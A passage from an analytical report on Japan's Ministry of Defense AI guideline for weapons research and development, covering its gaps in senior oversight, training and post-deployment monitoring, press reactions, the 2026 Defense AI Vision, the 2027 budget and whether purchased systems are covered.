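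The Declaration gives the ability to disengage or deactivate a system as an example of a safeguard, while B-6 calls only for a "safety mechanism". An office could perhaps meet B-6 without an off switch, but reviewers applying B-1 would probably still expect operators to be able to stop the system.

**Senior oversight.** Steene and Jenks say that measure C requires senior officials to oversee specific AI systems, beyond their general supervision of the military. Their example is an American directive under which senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Japan's internal AI council makes a comparable decision before a project starts, but the ministry does not state in the Guideline how senior its members must be. Before operation, the Guideline provides for a technical review by AI specialists, not a second decision by senior officials.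 Japan could still satisfy measure C if the ministry's ordinary procedures require senior officials to approve the equipment, but the Guideline alone does not establish that.

Measure G of the Political Declaration calls for training both operators and the commanders who approve the use of a system, partly to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking. B-2 addresses this bias through design. It requires a system that operators can learn to use and that discourages excessive reliance. Good design makes training easier but doesn't replace it. B-2 also mentions only operators, though a commander who never touches the controls may also need to know that the software performs badly in fog. The armed forces would have to fill this gap with their own training rules.

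**Monitoring after deployment.** The widest gap concerns measure I, which calls for testing throughout a system's life. If the system keeps learning, measure I also calls for monitoring or other checks that it has not lost critical safety features. The Guideline prepares for this by requiring a way to correct faults that operators find (B-2) and AI that is easy to maintain (B-5). But it has no rule that obliges a unit to monitor the system or report its failures once development ends.

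Retraining makes this gap more serious. Suppose the navy retrains the armed vessel's software on pictures of a new enemy ship. The new version might recognize that ship but become worse at recognizing fishing boats, so the earlier test results would no longer be reliable. The reviews would apply again if the ministry treated the update as a new development project, but not if it treated the update as maintenance.

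The ministry was aware of the problem. In the Japanese appendix, it quotes a B-5 question that covers whether the office has considered the effects of retraining during operation (運用段階おける再学習の影響). But those words are missing from the reviewers' list of questions and from the entire English translation. They may be left over from an earlier draft.

The guideline covers research and development, so it stops applying when development ends. Japan could meet the rest of measure I through separate rules for the armed forces. Australia instead chose a single policy, its Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which applies from research and design through deployment and use to decommissioning.

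## How the Guideline was received and what has happened since

On June 7, 2025, the day after the announcement, the Asahi Shimbun and the Yomiuri Shimbun reported that the ministry would not permit work on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, according to a South Korean newspaper's summary of their coverage (*Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'... Restrictions on Development of Uncontrollable Weapons*, The Asia Business Daily). The ban as summarized is broader than Requirement A-2, which may leave room for a weapon that picks its own target after a person launches it.

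The newspaper's summary also gets the two risk classes wrong. It describes high-risk weapons as those whose AI can identify a target and attack at once, and low-risk weapons as those with a person involved in the attack. Under the Guideline, a human decision does not lower a weapon's class, so a project still goes to review if AI finds the target and a soldier presses the button. A reader relying on the summary would conclude that weapons with an operator do not need review. These weapons will probably make up most of what reviewers see.

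The Asahi Shimbun added that the ministry also intended to promote the use of AI in weapons development, which matches the second of the two aims Nakatani had announced.

### Independence and disclosure

The Japan Times questioned whether the reviews can be objective when ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, and pointed out that the reviews depend on how much proprietary AI data companies disclose.

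The ministry can partly answer concerns about the objectivity of its reviews. The reviewers include legal experts and are separate from the project office, which has a schedule and a budget to protect. But the reviewers work for the same ministry, which wants more AI in its equipment, and they don't have to consult outsiders.

Like Japan's guideline, the American directive on autonomous weapons provides for review by officials. Secrecy makes a fully independent panel difficult, because its members would have to learn how a weapon recognizes targets and therefore how an enemy might fool it.

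Publishing results would be easier. None of the review steps includes announcing the outcome, but the ministry could publish how many projects passed and failed each year without revealing any designs, which would also fit Japan's promise of openness under the Political Declaration. Without these figures, nobody outside the ministry can tell whether the panel ever rejects a project.

Getting companies to disclose data is the harder problem. The Guideline cannot itself oblige a company to give reviewers the data they need for Requirement B-4, so the company's contract would have to do so. A startup whose training data is its main asset might refuse such a contract.

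Reviewers could then test the finished model without seeing the data, but tests reveal only the faults testers think to look for. The armed vessel's software might pass every trial in daylight, while a reviewer with access to the training data could notice that it contains no pictures of fishing boats at night and ask for a trial in the dark.

### Analysts and advisers

The conflict between disclosure and recruitment matters because the ministry wrote the Guideline partly to attract partners. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning* (Hinata-Yamaguchi, 2026) lists this as one of the Guideline's three purposes. Japanese universities and civilian companies have long hesitated to work with the military, partly because of the pacifist constitution, fear of militarism, and some organizations' expectation of strict regulation. Published rules may reassure those who worry about how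 their work will be used, but they are less likely to ease concerns about regulation, since the Guideline adds reviews.

The other two purposes Hinata-Yamaguchi identifies are to show that Japan follows the international and domestic debate on ethical military AI, and to improve its credibility in information security. Allies have worried about Japan's information security, particularly after China hacked its defense network. The Guideline offers them little on this point, because an ally deciding whether to share secret data would want to know which security controls exist, not merely that a project office had "considered" them. Hinata-Yamaguchi also concedes that the rules are "no silver bullet".

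Hinata-Yamaguchi describes Japan's progress on defense AI as "modest and incremental", with more work so far on institutions and procedures than on working systems. Hinata-Yamaguchi attributes this partly to shortages of specialists and a cautious bureaucracy, but does not single out the Guideline as an obstacle.

It also raises a danger that neither Requirement A nor Requirement B directly addresses. Software that assesses threats might misclassify a provocation meant to intimidate as the start of an attack, and faster decisions would leave less time to correct the error. Around Japan, where intimidation is common, this could start a war. Reviewers check whether a weapon can attack lawfully and reliably, but a system that meets both standards could still lead a commander to use force too early.

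The Defense Science and Technology Board (2026), which advises the ministry, wrote in April that Japan had only begun to make rules for AI in equipment. In its report, *防衛科学技術委員会レポート（AI）*, which does not represent official policy, the board described the Guideline as a precondition for designing and operating equipment. It recommended applying the Guideline thoroughly and revising it based on experience from operations.

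Such lessons will take time. The board noted that the Joint Staff began work with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries on new command-and-control software in fiscal 2024, and that the armed forces would run trials after the planned start of operations at the end of fiscal 2026. The board also wanted Japan to speed up work on combat drones that fly with crewed fighters. It described these drones as making "autonomous attack decisions" (自律的な攻撃判断) in cooperation with the crewed aircraft. A project to build one would be a demanding test of A-2, because reviewers would have to decide how much control the pilot must have before the drone attacks.

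### Signs of use

Little public information exists about how the ministry has applied the Guideline. The board recommended applying it thoroughly but named no project that had passed or failed. The ministry's overview includes four research projects as examples of its AI work, not as cases that reviewers had examined. It is therefore unclear from these sources whether the rules have ever stopped or changed a weapon.

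The Guideline's text seems to have stayed the same until at least spring 2026. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), a government survey of the situation as of March 13, 2026, lists the Guideline among current rules and links to version 1.

### The Defense AI Vision

The ministry instead revised the 2024 Basic Policy, which sits above the Guideline. Shinjiro Koizumi, now defense minister, told the Diet in October 2026 that he intended to update it, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti in *Япония представит новую концепцию применения ИИ в сфере обороны* (2026). The ministry published the result, the Defense AI Vision, on November 27. Some English headlines, such as *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov* (2026), could lead readers to confuse the Vision with the Guideline. The Vision is a general policy for all the ministry's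 AI, including office software, and has no review procedure comparable to the Guideline's.

Its five principles, in the order given by Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026), are:

1. Humans hold judgment and responsibility.
2. Use is responsible and based on law and rules.
3. AI is safe, reliable and transparent, and people are accountable for it.
4. The ministry secures lasting and autonomous access to the technology and data it needs.
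5. The ministry starts from the mission, and introduces and improves AI quickly.

Kyodo News saw stronger language on human oversight in the ministry's new AI policy, in a report The Straits Times published as *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026). The 2024 policy said that "human involvement must be ensured", while the new one says that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". The new wording is clearer about who answers for a mistake. But it does not guarantee that people will make more of the decisions, because an officer could bear ultimate responsibility for fifty drones without having approved any of their attacks.

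Another passage adds to this uncertainty. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the ministry wants people to set the AI's purpose and the limits of its authority, supervise it according to use and risk, and step in when necessary, rather than merely check what it produces. That might be better than having a tired operator approve every suggestion, but it might also mean that the machine acts unless somebody stops it, which would put the human "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". For command and control, at least, the ministry says explicitly that it does not want AI to decide. It wants AI to sort information and narrow the options so that a commander can decide sooner.

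The ministry repeats that Japan has declared that it does not intend to develop "fully autonomous lethal weapons that human involvement does not reach". The Japanese phrase is almost identical to the one in A-2 and has the same ambiguity. The ministry does not draw on the more practical description of LAWS that the CCW conference had endorsed six days earlier.

The Vision probably leaves the Guideline in force. The ministry says it will ensure that AI-equipped systems are legal and used responsibly under "relevant rules", which for development projects most likely include the Guideline. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's detailed account does not name the Guideline in that passage, but it mentions no repeal either. It also reports that the ministry intends to keep and develop the 2024 policy's ideas on human involvement and responsible use.

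The Vision goes further than the Guideline in two areas. It calls for monitoring during operation, regular reassessment, checks after updates and, where necessary, a return to the previous version of the software. These measures would help in the earlier case of the retrained vessel, because someone would have to look for new errors and could restore the old model. The ministry also promises users and supervisors the training against automation bias that B-2 lacks.

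The Vision may also ease the disclosure problem. The ministry wants to be able to decide for itself when to update, stop or replace an outside product, and to check whether it can retrieve data and specifications when a contract ends. A contract written to allow this would give reviewers some of the information they need for B-4. But in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか*, the journalist Kojima (2026) argues that independence from particular suppliers will be hard to achieve because American AI companies are dominant.

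Kojima also finds the Vision more assertive than the "somewhat restrained" policy of 2024, because the ministry now wants AI to change how it exerts military power as well as solve particular problems. So far these are principles, and the ministry has left budgets, dates and the choice of priority projects to an implementation plan it has yet to write. The ministry's chief digital officer will also take charge of AI and data.

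### The 2027 budget request

The ministry's spending plans show where it wants to go faster. In August 2026, Japan's Ministry of Defense requested about nine trillion yen for fiscal 2027, with further sums to follow once the government revises its three main security documents at the end of the year. It said it aimed to become the organization that makes the best use of unmanned systems in the world. Its main items include:

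- buying attack drones, and other drones for surveillance and targeting
- a decision-support system for the Joint Operations Command
- research on launching long-range missiles from unmanned underwater vehicles
- a trial of satellites whose onboard AI combines information and communicates with missiles

The ministry plans to field a system early to help commanders select targets and see the current situation, using existing foreign technology while it strengthens Japan's own. In April, the science board had recommended that Japan develop and manage its command-and-control system at home for reasons of sovereignty. The Vision allows for both approaches, since it says that autonomy does not mean making everything in Japan.

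For fiscal 2026, Japan's Ministry of Defense budgeted 100.1 billion yen for unmanned systems, with a layered coastal defense called SHIELD due in fiscal 2027. A draft of the next five-year program proposes buying more than 50,000 unmanned systems, according to a Kyodo report relayed by the Chinese portal Sina in *日本拟修改安保三文件强调AI运用* (2026). Japan may scale back that purchase. Kojima cites a Kyodo report that the government was considering just under 60 trillion yen for defense over five years, below the ministry's estimate of 70 to 80 trillion.

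Recent wars explain much of the hurry. The ministry concluded from its analysis of the conflict between Iran and the US-Israeli side that the Self-Defense Forces must not fall behind the speed of American decision-making, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). A day later, a Tokyo Shimbun editorial drew the opposite lesson from the same war. It cited reports that an AI targeting error may have led to the bombing of a primary school in Minab, Iran, and argued that wide-ranging missile strikes on targets chosen with AI cannot count as the minimum force that Japan's defensive policy permits. This account of the editorial comes from China Central Television's *日本将AI用于军事 日媒批其或违背“专守防卫”原则* (2026), and the Chinese state broadcaster had its own reasons for publicizing it.

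Chinese state media have criticized Japan's military AI in general, and their criticism is best read as aligned with the Chinese government. In People's Daily Online's *日本の漸進的な軍用AI導入に潜む多重の危険性* (2026), the scholar Meng Mingming accuses Japan of testing robots in uncontroversial roles, such as search and rescue, as a step toward arming them. Neither the article nor the broadcaster's report on the editorial mentions the Guideline.

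Meng's claim about Japan's motives goes beyond the evidence in the article, but the sequence it describes is possible under the Guideline. A rescue robot whose AI only steers would be low-risk and go through self-assessment. Arming the robot later would require review, but only if the AI affected the weapon and the ministry treated the conversion as a new development project.

Not all Chinese commentary was hostile. In China Central Television's *搭建无人化作战体系 日本计划研发战术AI卫星* (2026), the military commentator Shao Yongling said that people would remain in control of the planned decision-support system because it does not make decisions itself.

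### Whether the rules cover purchased systems

The Guideline treats these budget items differently depending on how the ministry obtains them. The satellite trial is research, and its AI could affect where a missile goes, so the trial should go to the legal and policy review if "the system" includes the missile. Buying a finished drone from a manufacturer's catalog involves no Japanese prototype, so the purchase appears to fall outside the Guideline, even if the drone carries the same recognition software as one Japan developed itself.

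The ministry could still apply the Guideline to purchased products in two ways. It could treat substantial changes to a foreign product, such as retraining its model on Japanese data, as a development project. It could also use the flexibility of the phrase "as a general rule" to review purchases voluntarily.

Other rules apply to purchases, with varying force:

| Rule | Does it reach purchased systems? |
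|---|---|
| The Guideline | Apparently not, unless the ministry develops them further |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Yes, it covers acquiring a new weapon |
| Japan's pledge on unlawful weapons | Yes, Japan will not operate them |
| Japan's statement on fully autonomous lethal weapons | Not expressly, it refers to developing them |
| Political Declaration | Yes, it covers deployment and use, but is not binding |
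| Defense AI Vision | Yes, in principle, since it extends to operation |

Japan's statement that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons does not literally rule out buying them. Buying one would still contradict Japan's position that states must not permit such weapons internationally. The ministry could close this gap by adding the word "acquire" to the statement.

Article 36 is the strongest of these rules because it is binding, but it does not require Japan to ask the seventeen technical questions. Those questions would also be harder to answer for a purchased drone, because the foreign manufacturer has already trained the model and may refuse to reveal how. The ministry would therefore have to negotiate for that information before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

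Imported targeting software could escape the Guideline because it is bought rather than developed by Japan. Even if Japan had developed it, it might count as low-risk if it had no direct connection to a weapon. The science board noted that Anduril's Lattice, an American product of this kind, can propose targets and pass the resulting decisions on to weapons. There would be a strong case for reviewing a Japanese project to build the same thing.
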